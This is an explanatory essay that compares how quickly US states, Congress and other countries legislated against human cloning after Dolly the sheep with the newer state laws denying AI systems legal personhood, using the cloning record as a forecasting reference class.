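# How fast legislatures ban morally charged technologies, and what human cloning suggests for AI personhood law

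## What are cloning bans and AI personhood laws?

A cloning ban is a law against creating a human being as a genetic copy of another. An AI personhood ban is a law that denies artificial intelligence (AI) systems the status of legal person. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, such as a human being or a corporation. Many governments passed cloning bans in the years after February 1997, when news broke that scientists in Scotland had cloned an adult sheep. AI personhood bans are much newer. Idaho enacted the first in 2022 and Utah the second in 2024, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

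In both cases, legislators acted before what they feared had happened. Nobody had cloned a human when the cloning bans passed, and no court had recognised an AI system as a person when Idaho passed its law. This similarity is the reason to ask whether the nearly thirty-year history of cloning bans can help forecast bans on AI personhood.

### From an udder cell to a lamb

Nearly every cell in an animal's body carries the same genes in its nucleus, the compartment that holds the chromosomes. As an embryo grows, its cells specialise into types such as skin, muscle and udder, a process called differentiation. For a long time, biologists did not know whether differentiation permanently altered the genes. If it did, the nucleus of an adult cell could never direct the growth of a whole animal. Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues (1997) reported in *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian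 cells* that they had grown a live lamb, Dolly, from the udder cell of an adult ewe. In at least that cell, differentiation had not irreversibly changed the genetic material needed to make a sheep.

The technique is called somatic cell nuclear transfer ("somatic" means "of the body"). The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) describes the steps. A scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg and replaces them with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied. The scientist then stimulates the egg, which sometimes starts to divide. After about five days, a successful egg has become a blastocyst, an early embryo of roughly 100 cells. The scientist transfers the blastocyst to a female's uterus, and if the pregnancy succeeds, she gives birth to a clone. Most attempts fail. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos,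 according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet*.

Some forms of cloning are older than Dolly. Researchers had spent more than forty years transferring nuclei from animal embryos and fetuses, and laboratories could also split an embryo, as happens naturally with identical twins. But someone who copies an embryo cannot know what sort of adult it would have become, whereas Dolly was copied from a grown ewe. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Clinton asked to report on human cloning, described her as a "delayed" genetic twin and attributed the public's alarm to the prospect of delayed human twins. Sheep are mammals, like people, and none of the steps is specific to sheep. According to the Commission, human cloning moved from science fiction towards a "genuine scientific possibility" on 23 February 1997, when the British newspaper *The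 Observer* broke the story.

Human cloning proved harder than the headlines implied. In primates, proteins essential to cell division lie close to the egg's chromosomes, so removing the chromosomes usually removes the proteins too. Researchers did eventually clone macaque monkeys, which *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells Can Produce Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer-Derived Pluripotent Stem Cells* attributes to better control of chemical marks on the transferred DNA. In July 2026, *Klonen ist 30 Jahre nach Dolly alltäglich*, from the Swiss public broadcaster SRF, noted that no human clone had followed. The technique is still inefficient and costly, according to Dushyanthen (2026), in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born*.

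A human clone would also be less similar to the original person than the word "clone" suggests. The egg would contribute a little DNA of its own, in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the clone would develop in a different womb and have a different upbringing. The first cloned cat had a different coat from the cat she was cloned from.

### Reproductive cloning and research cloning

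Nuclear transfer has two uses. Reproductive cloning means implanting the cloned embryo in a uterus so that it can grow into a child. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory until it is a blastocyst and then harvest its stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. Harvesting the cells destroys the embryo.

The technique is medically attractive because the stem cells carry the patient's own nuclear genes, so the patient's immune system should be less likely to reject tissue grown from them. Scientists have made human stem cell lines from cloned embryos.

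Reproductive and research cloning are identical up to the blastocyst stage, which makes a ban awkward to draft. Legislators can ban implantation, which leaves the laboratory work legal, or ban nuclear transfer with human cells, which stops both kinds of cloning. People who dislike cloning children but want new treatments will favour the narrower ban, but those who think it wrong to create an embryo and then destroy it will consider that ban worse than no law, because it would allow research cloning only if no embryo survives.

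### What makes something a legal person

In law, the word "person" covers more than human beings. A corporation can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, all in its own name, and it continues to exist when its shareholders change. Lawyers call it a person because it can do these things. Ships and municipalities also count as persons in American law.

Liebman, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, sets out two theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is any holder of legal rights or legal duties. The American legal scholar John Chipman Gray gave the classic statement of this theory in 1909, and it doesn't require a person to be human, alive or even tangible. An elephant or a computer would be a person in any legal system that gave it rights. Liebman quotes the philosopher Richard Tur, who called personhood an "empty slot" for whatever can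 have rights or duties.

Equating persons with rights-holders gives the wrong answer about either newborns or animals, depending on why one thinks rights exist. Some philosophers think rights exist to protect choices. A newborn cannot make the relevant choices, so on this view it has no rights and would not be a person, yet every court treats it as one. Other philosophers think rights exist to protect interests. Laws against cruelty protect the interests of dogs, so on this view dogs have rights and would be persons, yet no American court treats a dog as one.

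The legal scholar Visa Kurki therefore proposed the bundle theory, in which personhood is a cluster of "incidents". Some are active, such as the power to make contracts or bring lawsuits, and liability for one's own crimes and debts. Others are passive, such as protection of life and bodily integrity, the capacity to own property, and protection from being owned. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. A baby is a person with most of the passive incidents and almost none of the active ones. A dog has some protection against cruelty and can benefit from a trust, but has too few incidents to be a person. The law held enslaved people in the United States criminally liable, an active incident, but denied them nearly all the others.

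How much an AI personhood ban rules out depends on the theory of personhood. Suppose a state wanted an AI system, rather than its owner, to owe damages for harm the system caused. Under the orthodox theory, that single duty would make the system a person, so a personhood ban would rule it out. Under the bundle theory, the state could impose the duty and still consistently deny that the system was a person.

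Liebman argues that the Idaho and Utah statutes clash with both theories, partly because Utah's sponsor equated "person" with "human being". This criticism applies more to the sponsor's statement than to the laws, which leave corporate personhood intact. And under the orthodox theory, the law determines who or what is a person, so a legislature is free to withhold personhood.

### Why feelings are a separate question

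Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pleasure or pain. Under current law, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. Corporations are legal persons even though they feel nothing. Elephants are sentient, but in 2022 New York's highest court declined to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person who could challenge her confinement. Legislatures can also grant personhood well before a being can feel anything. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in *California Law Review*, points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people.

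The arguments for AI personhood also divide into moral and practical ones. The moral argument is that if an AI system could suffer, its suffering would matter, and legal rights would be a way to protect it. The practical argument is that when an AI system causes harm its makers neither intended nor could have foreseen, it may be hard to hold anyone liable, and some scholars would make the system itself liable or let it serve as a trustee or company director. Critics reply that companies could use such a "person" to shield themselves from liability. A legislature could accept the practical argument even for a machine that everyone agreed was not sentient.

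Sentience is still relevant, though. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes persons whom the law creates from persons whom it recognises. A legislature can create or abolish a corporation, but human beings exist whatever a legislature does, and their rights as persons rest on facts about what they are. Proof that an AI system could feel pain would be a strong reason for the law to recognise it as it recognises people, but little reason to make it a kind of company. The issue is hypothetical for now. Alexander and colleagues find that wherever lawmakers or courts have ruled on the matter, AI systems are legally objects, not persons.

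### Three kinds of law

An act ban forbids people to do something. One example is in the California Health and Safety Code's *Human Cloning* (2024) chapter: "No person shall clone a human being or engage in human reproductive cloning." The wording dates from 2002, when California amended an earlier ban of 1997, according to The New Atlantis' *Appendix* on state cloning laws. A scientist who implants a cloned embryo in California breaks this law, and the offence is an event that an investigator could in principle discover and prove.

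A status ban bars courts and officials from recognising a legal status. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter, governmental entities "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" anything on a list including artificial intelligence, bodies of water, weather and plants. These entities include courts, the state legislature, local councils and agencies that make rules or decide cases. Because the law binds only public bodies, a court could break it by letting an AI system sue in its own name, but an engineer could not break it by building an AI system, however humanlike.

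A non-sentience declaration is a statutory clause stating that AI systems have no sentience or consciousness. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill introduced in the 2025–2026 session, includes the words "AI systems are declared to be nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law. A separate clause denies them personhood. The declaration would probably make scientific testimony that a machine was suffering of little use in an Ohio court, because the law would already define the machine as nonsentient. It would not ban anyone from building AI systems or change what those systems feel, if they feel anything.

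Cloning bans mostly prohibit actions, while AI personhood bans deny AI systems a legal status. This difference is a reason not to use one as a guide to the other.

### Measuring how fast legislatures move

A law can be "fast" in at least three senses, and it can be fast in one but slow in another.

Response time is the time from a trigger event to an enacted law. A trigger event is a public event, such as a discovery or a court ruling, that sets off a burst of lawmaking. For cloning, the natural starting point is 23 February 1997, when the public learned of Dolly the sheep, rather than her birth on 5 July 1996. AI personhood has no such obvious trigger, and without one, response time cannot be measured. When a colleague asked Representative Tammy Nichols, the sponsor of Idaho's bill, whether efforts to win personhood for nonhumans were causing problems in the state, she said there were none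 and called the bill "proactive".

Passage time, the time from a bill's introduction to its signature, is easier to establish because legislatures keep dated records. The tracking service BillTrack50 (2024) lists Utah's bill as introduced on 16 January 2024 and signed on 20 March, 64 days later. The bill that became law in Idaho had its first committee hearing on 1 March 2022, and the governor signed it about a month later, on 31 March. It replaced an earlier version that the same committee had heard on 23 February, and counting from that hearing adds six days. Both laws took effect some time after they were signed, Idaho's in July 2022 and Utah's in May 2024.

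The rate of spread is the number of other jurisdictions that adopt a similar law in a given period after the first one does. Laws can spread slowly even when each legislature passes its own quickly. Idaho and Utah each took about two months or less to pass their laws, but Utah followed Idaho after almost two years.

Response time and passage time can be measured only for laws that pass. A legislature that debates a ban for a decade and never enacts it, as the United States Congress did with cloning, is left out of the average. The average can therefore make legislatures in general look quick, even if the slower ones never pass a ban.

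### What a reference class does for a forecaster

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how often or how fast something happens. Suppose the question is whether a particular state will ban AI personhood within five years. A forecaster could reason from the details: who governs the state, what its voters think, which lobbyists are active. The trouble is that details make almost any outcome look natural. The alternative is to begin by counting. If forty legislatures had faced a comparable question and ten had acted within five years, the starting estimate would be 25 percent, and the details would then push it up or down. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.)

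The success rate of attempts to ban AI personhood depends on which attempts are counted. A forecaster who counted only Idaho and Utah would find that every attempt succeeded, but only because those states were chosen for having passed bans. In 2023 a North Dakota bill proposed a similar ban, but the legislature amended it into a general definition of "person" that prohibited nothing. It should be counted as a failed attempt, even though the amended bill became law. Bills that died elsewhere should be counted too.

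There is also no correct size for the reference class. A narrow class, such as state laws on AI personhood, contains very similar cases, but only a few, all from 2022 or later. That record is too short to show how many states act within a decade or how many later reverse their decisions. Cloning bans provide more cases and a much longer record, but using them requires assuming that legislators will respond to AI somewhat as they responded to cloning.

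## How quickly did governments act after Dolly the sheep?

Within ten days of the news about Dolly, President Clinton had cut off federal money for human cloning and members of Congress had filed three bills against it. Bans took longer. California enacted the first American ban after seven months, Britain took almost five years, and more than half of the states that ever banned cloning did so in 2004 or later. Whether this counts as fast depends largely on the date one counts from.

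### The first seven months

Most of the early dates below come from two reports titled *Cloning*, by Wright (2004) and Stith-Coleman (1998) of the Congressional Research Service, which works for members of the US Congress. Stith-Coleman dates the news to 24 February rather than 23 February, which would make every figure one day shorter.

| Date | Step | Days since 23 February 1997 |
|---|---|---|
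| 24 February 1997 | Clinton asks the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for a report | 1 |
| 27 February 1997 | First bill in Congress, S. 368, against federal funding | 4 |
| 4 March 1997 | Clinton bans federal funding | 9 |
| 5 March 1997 | First bill in Congress to ban human cloning itself, H.R. 923 | 10 |
| 9 June 1997 | The Commission reports | 106 |
| 4 October 1997 | California's governor signs SB 1344 | 223 |
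| 7 January 1998 | Richard Seed describes his cloning clinic on national radio | 318 |
| 3 June 1998 | Michigan's governor signs a ban | 465 |
| 4 December 2001 | The United Kingdom's ban becomes law | 1,745 |

Clinton could act in nine days because a presidential memorandum needs no vote and an existing rule already restricted much of the same funding. Since January 1996, the federal health department had been barred from funding cloning research on human embryos, and the memorandum extended that restriction to all federally supported research. It did not apply to privately funded work, so Clinton could only ask private clinics to hold off on human cloning. According to Stith-Coleman, more than 300 American fertility clinics operated without federal money and with little federal oversight, and these were the most likely places for anyone to try cloning a child.

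The first bill in Congress, Senator Christopher Bond's S. 368, also dealt only with federal funds (quoted in BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans*, 1997). H.R. 923, introduced in the House six days later, would have banned human cloning regardless of who funded it.

Clinton gave the Commission 90 days, and it took 105. It advised Congress to ban attempts to create a child by cloning, in both the public and private sectors, because it judged the technique not yet safe. It also recommended that the law expire after a set time, so that legislators would have to reconsider the question, and that it not restrict other research. Clinton sent Congress a draft bill that followed this advice and asked for "prompt enactment", but nobody introduced it that year.

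State legislators acted without waiting for the Commission. Abel (1998), in *1997 California Legislative Service 688 (West)*, lists 21 measures from 14 states in the 1997 sessions, and some show signs of haste. The Florida House of Representatives' *House Bill 1237* (1997) would have made it a serious felony to clone "the DNA of any human being". Laboratories copy human DNA every day to make medicines and to match samples for the police. According to a biotechnology lobbyist, the sponsors withdrew the bill once they understood that it would have stopped biomedical research in the state.

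Only California's bill became a ban that year. State senator Patrick Johnston had introduced a five-year moratorium by 21 March, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Rush by States to Ban Cloning Draws Ire, Again and Again* reported that he presented it as a way to start a public debate and as an alternative to a permanent ban. The resulting law followed the Commission's main recommendations. It covered only cloning meant to start a pregnancy, so it did not restrict laboratories that copied cells or tissue. Even so, at least 197 days passed between introduction and signature, about three times as long as Utah later took for its AI personhood ban.

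### Richard Seed and the second wave

According to Abel, public concern had faded by December 1997, and some commentators had begun to treat the first human clone as a matter of time. On 5 December, Richard Seed, a physicist from the Chicago area, announced at a symposium on reproductive technologies that he intended to clone people. His plan became headline news only a month later, when he repeated it on National Public Radio. He said he had a team of doctors and four volunteer couples, and wanted to open his clinic before Congress outlawed the procedure.

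In his weekly radio address on 10 January, Clinton urged Congress to act. On 20 January the head of the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, said the agency already had authority over human cloning and would take legal action against anyone who tried it without permission. A *Boston Herald* editorial called the claim "highly dubious", since cloning need not involve any new drug. Members of Congress filed six more bills between 27 January and 4 February. Abel's list for early 1998 has 34 measures from 21 state legislatures, 15 of which were not on the 1997 list.

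Some of the increase was due to the legislative calendar rather than to Seed. Many state legislatures sit only in the first months of the year. The news about Dolly came in late February, when many of them were well into their sessions, whereas Seed went on the radio in the first full week of January, just as they were opening. Coincidence also made Europe look quicker than it was. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning on 12 January 1998, five days after the interview, but they had planned the signing for months.

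Few of these bills became law, so the number introduced reflects alarm better than it predicts law. Of the 21 states on Abel's 1998 list, only Michigan and Rhode Island enacted bans that year. Minnesota's Senate bill was more typical. It went to committee on 26 January and was returned to its author on 16 February, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Human cloning prohibition* (1998) page.

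### How Michigan's stalled bill came back

Michigan's ban began as an ordinary, neglected bill. Representative Kirk Profit introduced House Bill 4846 on 28 May 1997, 94 days after the news about Dolly, and it did not get a hearing for another 237 days. The House staff summary of the bill, the Michigan Legislature's *Prohibit Cloning* (1998), is dated 15 January 1998, eight days after Seed's interview.

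The legislation then moved quickly, according to *Human Cloning Ban*, a chronology by Right to Life of Michigan, a campaign group that backed it. On 14 January another representative filed a companion bill to stop state funding of cloning. The House health committee heard both bills on 20 January, together with a third that made cloning a felony, and sent all three to the floor. The House passed them a week later by 92 votes to 11. A senator added a fourth bill in February, the Senate approved all four unanimously on 28 April, and the House gave final approval on 19 May. Governor John Engler signed them on 3 June.

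Legislative staff thought at the time that Seed had prompted Michigan's legislature to act. *Prohibit Cloning of Humans* (1998), the legislature's analysis, attributes a "public outcry for regulation" to his announcement, and the timing fits. There is some doubt, because committees often take up leftover bills in January and the chronology doesn't make clear who scheduled the hearing or when. But two of the bills dated from 1997, and neither had reached the House floor before Seed, who was from a neighbouring state, said on the radio that he would clone children. Michigan's two-year legislative session also helped, because it meant Profit's bill was still pending when Seed made his announcement.

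Surprisingly, the bill's definition of cloning widened before it passed. Profit's original text defined cloning as "the asexual growing of a genetically identical human being". The enacted version defined it as using nuclear transfer "to produce a human embryo", which also covers research cloning. Dissenters worried that the bill would discourage legitimate science, but the sponsors kept adjusting the definitions in talks with researchers, and according to the Michigan Legislature's *Prohibit Human Cloning* (1998) analysis, the drug makers' association ended up neutral on the bill.

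Michigan's law was signed 465 days after Dolly, 371 days after the introduction of Profit's bill and 147 days after Seed's interview. The Michigan Compiled Laws' entry for *The Human Cloning Funding Prohibition Act* (1998) shows that the funding part of the package did not take effect until 23 March 1999, 293 days after the signature. If Seed had been ready to start in 1998, the new law would have come too late to stop him.

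### Britain's nineteen-day Act

When the news about Dolly broke, Britain already had a law and a regulator that ministers believed covered cloning. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required anyone who created or used a human embryo outside the body to have a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which had said it would never license reproductive cloning. But the Act described the embryos it governed as "live human embryos where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation, so the Act might not have covered cloned embryos.

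The government knew about this in 1997 and asked for a barrister's opinion. The barrister advised that a court would follow the Act's purpose, which was to regulate the creation and use of embryos, rather than its literal words. Ministers relied on this advice, but in August 2000 they promised to write the ban into statute anyway. The governing Labour Party put the promise in its election manifesto, but the new government left it out of its first legislative programme. On 4 July 2001, according to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament's debates, the health minister Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that a bill would come "as soon as parliamentary time allows". He added that reproductive cloning could not happen in Britain because the Authority would refuse a licence.

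The ProLife Alliance, which opposed all human cloning, argued in court that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, Mr Justice Crane agreed. He acknowledged that the government had a "powerful case" but preferred the literal reading. The ruling meant that anyone in Britain could create a cloned embryo and implant it without permission, so, as one MP pointed out, the group had deregulated the cloning it wanted to stop.

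The Health Secretary announced a bill the next day. The explanatory notes to the statute, the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), record what followed:

- 21 November: the government introduces the bill in the House of Lords.
- 26 November: the Lords take it through every stage in one day.
- 29 November: the House of Commons does the same.
- 4 December: the bill receives Royal Assent and comes into force at once.

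That makes 19 days from the ruling and 13 from the bill's introduction.

In the Lords debate of 26 November 2001, recorded in Hansard, Lord Hunt admitted that a government that loses such a case ordinarily waits for its appeal, but he argued that the risk of a cloned child was too great to leave the gap open. In the Commons, his colleague Hazel Blears cited people abroad who had said they would come to Britain to clone, and peers named one of them, the Italian doctor Severino Antinori. The day before the Lords debate, a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, had announced the first cloned human embryos, although these stopped growing after dividing into a few cells. However, the MP Lynne Jones told her constituents in *Topical Issue, week ending 30 November 2001* (2001) that there was "no imminent threat" of cloned babies.

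The Act is very short. It creates one offence, placing in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", and defines it without the word "cloning". The government left out research cloning, on which Parliament disagreed, and promised to return to it if the appeal failed. Baroness Knight of Collingtree told the Lords that "rushed legislation and good law are bad bedfellows". She pointed out that the bill would not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb. Baroness Walmsley objected that a Lords committee was about to report on the subject and that nobody had consulted it. Blears conceded in the Commons that such questions would have to wait for the appeal and the committee's report.

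The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002, as a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002) confirms, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, sided with the government in March 2003. As Progress Educational Trust observed, the final decision meant that the licensing system had covered cloned embryos all along. The fastest cloning ban on record therefore closed a gap that would have lasted only 64 days without it, though nobody could have known that in November.

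The nineteen-day figure shows how quickly a parliament can act when the government sets its timetable and nobody will defend the conduct in question, but it greatly overstates how fast Britain responded to a new technology. The Act came about 16 months after the government promised it and 1,745 days after the news about Dolly.

### The spread across American states

Published counts of the state bans differ, mainly because they include different kinds of laws. Sonfield, in *Not Waiting for Congress to Act*, found five states with explicit bans in February 2002. Quintero (2002), in *Cloning Californians*, counted six that year by including Missouri, which had then only barred state funding for research on cloning people. Feder (2003), in *State Laws on Human Cloning*, counted nine states in May 2003, again including Missouri. The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes cloning, lists 18 states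 in *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), but one of them is Minnesota, whose 1973 law on embryo research may not cover cloned embryos.

The table below places a state in the year it first banned reproductive cloning for both private and public researchers. A separate column covers states that had only partial measures at the time, such as funding limits.

| Year | First ban on reproductive cloning | Bans in force at year's end | Partial measures in states without a ban |
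|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | California | 1 | |
| 1998 | Michigan, Rhode Island | 3 | |
| 1999 | Louisiana | 4 | |
| 2000 | none | 4 | South Dakota (embryo research) |
| 2001 | Virginia | 5 | Missouri (funding; passed by early 2002, exact year uncertain) |
| 2002–2003 | Iowa, Arkansas, North Dakota | 7 | |
| 2004 | New Jersey, South Dakota | 9 | |
| 2005 | Connecticut, Massachusetts | 11 | Indiana (funding, state universities, hospitals) |
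| 2006 | Maryland, Missouri | 13 | |
| 2007 | none | 13 | New York (funding) |
| 2008 | Illinois | 14 | Louisiana, Nebraska (funding) |
| 2009 | Montana, Oklahoma | 16 | Minnesota (funding at the state university) |
| 2010 | Arizona | 16 | |
| 2011–2012 | none | 16 | |
| 2013 | none; Rhode Island restores its ban | 17 | |
| 2014–2015 | none | 17 | |

The running total does not always match the new entries because Louisiana's ban expired in 2003 and Rhode Island had no ban between 2010 and 2013. The New Atlantis dates Iowa's ban to 2007, but Iowa must have passed its first ban between February 2002, when Sonfield lists none, and May 2003, when Feder describes one. The 2007 law was a narrower ban.

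One of the fifty states had a ban a year after the news of Dolly. Five had passed one within five years, 14 within ten, and 18 (36 percent) by 2015. Among those 18 states, the median ban came in 2004, seven years after the news. That delay is probably the most useful number in the cloning record for a forecaster, and it is much longer than the examples of California and Britain suggest.

Even the seven-year figure may make legislatures look faster than they were, because many of the later bans were hardly responses to Dolly. By then the debate had moved to stem cells. Seven of the ten states that passed their first ban in 2004 or later banned reproductive cloning but allowed research cloning. Maryland put its ban in an act that set up a fund for stem cell research, and Missouri's voters approved theirs as part of a "Stem Cell Research and Cures Initiative". In laws like these, the ban served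 mostly to reassure people that supporters of the research would not go as far as reproductive cloning.

New scares kept leading to new bills. By the end of January 2002, two months after Advanced Cell Technology's announcement, legislators in 15 states had filed cloning bills, which Sonfield calls a substantial increase on previous years. In late 2002 Clonaid, a company tied to the Raelian religious movement, claimed without evidence that the first cloned baby had been born. Feder found bills pending in 22 further states in May 2003. Again, few new bans followed, with three states passing their first in 2002 and 2003 combined.

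### What made some governments faster

Germany did not need a new law. Its Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 had already made it a crime to create an embryo with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or a person, living or dead. Elsewhere the wait was long:

- Japan passed its Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques in December 2000.
- Australia put a short prohibition into its Gene Technology Act the same month, then replaced it with a full Prohibition of Human Cloning Act in December 2002.
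- South Korea enacted its Bioethics and Safety Act in January 2004.
- Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act followed in March 2004.
- France made reproductive cloning an explicit crime in August 2004.

In France, President Chirac called for a ban in January 1998, on the same day that the country signed the European treaty, but an explicit national ban came only six and a half years later.

Much of the difference seems to come from what else each bill covered. Canada's Act also dealt with paid surrogacy and the sale of eggs and sperm, South Korea's with genetic testing and gene therapy, and the French law with organ donation and embryo research. Each of those subjects has its own opponents, so the cloning ban, which almost nobody opposed, had to wait while legislators settled the rest. Britain's bill contained only one offence. Japan's statute covered little besides cloning, and Japan acted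 more than three years before Canada, South Korea or France.

An older statute could speed up a ban or delay it. California and Michigan could add a ban to their existing health codes, so they did not have to design a regulator. In Britain, the 1990 Act delayed a ban for years because ministers could say that the Authority had the matter in hand. A judge's literal reading of the same Act then created the emergency. Lord Hunt had no time for a cloning bill in July 2001, but Parliament found two days for one in November because the ruling had made the delay embarrassing, though the timetable had barely changed.

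Dolly alone led mostly to bills, not laws. Michigan passed its law after a specific man planned to clone humans, and Britain passed its law after a court judgment. California passed a law without a further trigger of this kind, but the sponsor had asked only for a five-year pause.

The evidence on research cloning is more mixed. California and Britain did not ban it and moved quickly, but Michigan banned it and was also quick. Eight of the 18 states covered both kinds of cloning in their first ban, counting Virginia, whose law is ambiguous. Timing may explain part of this. Michigan enacted its ban in June 1998, five months before American scientists announced that they had grown human embryonic stem cells, so patients' groups had less reason to defend the research than they would later. A ban on both kinds could pass easily where it had few opponents, as in Michigan, where they never got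 more than 11 votes in the House. In the United States Senate, a larger opposition blocked such a ban on 11 February 1998, five weeks after Seed's interview.

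## Why did some countries ban cloning while the United States Congress did not?

Almost nobody in Congress defended the cloning of children. From 1997 onwards, members filed bills to ban it, but none became law. Some bills would also have banned cloning for research while others would have allowed it, and most supporters of each kind preferred having no federal law to having the other side's. In countries that passed bans, legislators had often settled the argument over embryo research earlier, kept it out of the bill, or had fewer chances to block one another.

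### The Senate fight of 1998

The Republican senators Christopher Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott sponsored S. 1601, the bill that failed in February 1998. It would have made it a crime to create a human embryo by nuclear transfer for any purpose, including research. Two Democrats, Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, proposed a rival bill. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* describes it as a ban on implanting cloned embryos, with a $1 million fine, explicit protection for research and expiry after ten years. From then on, most serious bills in Congress banned either all human cloning, like Bond's, or only reproductive cloning, like Feinstein's.

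The Republican leadership brought S. 1601 to the floor about a week after its introduction, without a committee hearing, and opponents filibustered it. Senate rules let a minority prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote for cloture, which ends the debate. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00010* records 42 votes for cloture and 54 against.

Both sides condemned cloned babies. "No one, I believe, in this body, supports human cloning," Feinstein said that morning, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998). Bond wanted a total ban partly because, he argued, implanting a cloned embryo would be simple once laboratories held them, and the government could not police it. He also thought it wrong to create embryos for research and then destroy them. He entered into the record a letter from Joel Brind, a biology professor in New York, who wrote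 that a law letting scientists clone embryos, provided they destroyed them, would be "worse than no legislation at all".

Opponents of the bill talked mostly about disease. Feinstein cited letters from 27 Nobel laureates. Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican whose daughter had diabetes, said the bill might block research into growing replacement pancreatic cells. Orrin Hatch, a Republican who opposed abortion, complained that the bill never defined "embryo" and asked whether a single cell made by nuclear transfer would count as one. BioWorld reporter Seachrist counted 11 Republicans who voted against cloture.

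The Feinstein bill never got a vote either. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*, the biotechnology industry officially supported it but made no effort to pass it once the Republican bill had failed. The industry had little reason to try. Kennedy had told the Senate that no reputable scientist wanted to clone a person and that nobody yet could, the Food and Drug Administration said it already had the power to stop anyone who tried, and having no law suited companies interested in research cloning.

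### Two bans in the House of Representatives

In December 2000 and January 2001, two teams of scientists announced that they would try to clone a human, which made it harder to call human cloning a distant prospect. Representative Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, proposed a total ban. His bill also outlawed importing any product derived from a cloned embryo, so American patients could not have used such treatments developed abroad. James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a narrow ban that would expire after ten years and would let researchers clone embryos if they told the government and promised not to use them to make a child.

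The House voted on both proposals on 31 July 2001. Greenwood offered his text as a substitute, which would have replaced Weldon's if it had passed. It failed, and members then voted on Weldon's bill. The House repeated this sequence in February 2003, two months after the company Clonaid claimed to have produced a cloned baby.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes–No | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
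| 11 February 1998 | Senate | End debate on taking up S. 1601 (total ban) | 42–54 | Failed; 60 needed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Replace Weldon's bill with Greenwood's (narrow ban) | 178–249 | Failed |
| 31 July 2001 | House | Pass Weldon's bill (total ban) | 265–162 | Passed; no Senate vote |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Replace Weldon's bill with Greenwood's (narrow ban) | 174–231 | Failed |
| 27 February 2003 | House | Pass Weldon's bill (total ban) | 241–155 | Passed; no Senate vote |
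| 6 June 2007 | House | Pass Diana DeGette's bill (narrow ban) | 204–213 | Failed |

The totals hide how few members opposed both bans. Human Life Action, a group that opposes abortion, published the 2001 votes member by member, and one can sort the 427 representatives who voted on both texts:

- 245 supported only Weldon's total ban.
- 158 supported only Greenwood's narrow ban.
- 20 supported both.
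- 4 supported neither.

So 423 of 427 members, or 99 percent, voted that day for some ban on cloning a child.

The division mostly followed party lines. In 2003, Republicans voted 198 to 16 for Weldon's bill and Democrats voted 139 to 42 against it, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 39*. The Center for Genetics and Society found that the 2001 vote split largely along the lines of the abortion debate. Even so, 12 liberal Democrats voted for Weldon's bill, including eight with perfect records of supporting abortion rights.

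### Why both sides could live with no law

Congress could pass a total ban, a narrow ban or no federal law. Members who wanted to protect embryos mostly agreed with Brind, so they ranked the total ban first and the narrow ban last. Members who wanted the research ranked the two bans the other way round. Hardly anyone's first choice was to have no law, but it was the second choice of both camps.

A bill also had to survive several veto points, or stages where opponents could stop it. It needed a majority in the House, in practice 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The House majority would not pass a narrow ban, and 41 senators could stop a total ban. President George W. Bush also opposed a narrow ban. *Bush asks Senate for total ban on cloning* (2002) reported that in April 2002 he warned the Senate not to "allow any kind of human cloning to come out of that chamber". On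 the eve of the 2003 House vote, according to Baptist Press, the White House again opposed any measure permitting the creation of cloned embryos for research.

The House votes largely bear out these rankings. In 2001, after Greenwood's substitute had failed, its 178 supporters had to choose between Weldon's bill and no bill, and 158 of them voted against Weldon's. The substitute vote is weaker evidence about the other camp, because members who rejected it could still vote for a total ban. The 2007 vote is a better test of that camp, because DeGette's narrow ban came up by itself and 213 members voted it down. Some may have hoped for a total ban later, but Weldon's bill had not advanced that year.

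Twenty representatives voted for both bans in 2001, which shows that some members would have accepted either law. A deadlock only requires that enough members at each veto point prefer no law to the other side's law, and that leaders can keep the waverers from having to choose.

### The stalemate in the Senate

Senate leaders spent much of 2002 arguing about the order of votes. In December 2001, Republicans had tried to attach a six-month moratorium on all human cloning to an unrelated bill, but gave up when they could not find 60 votes (BioCentury, *Senate cloning vote deferred*, 2001). Bush then backed the total ban sponsored by Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, while 40 Nobel laureates opposed it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). By June 2002, senators were about evenly split between Brownback's bill and a narrow ban from Feinstein and Kennedy, with about a dozen undecided.

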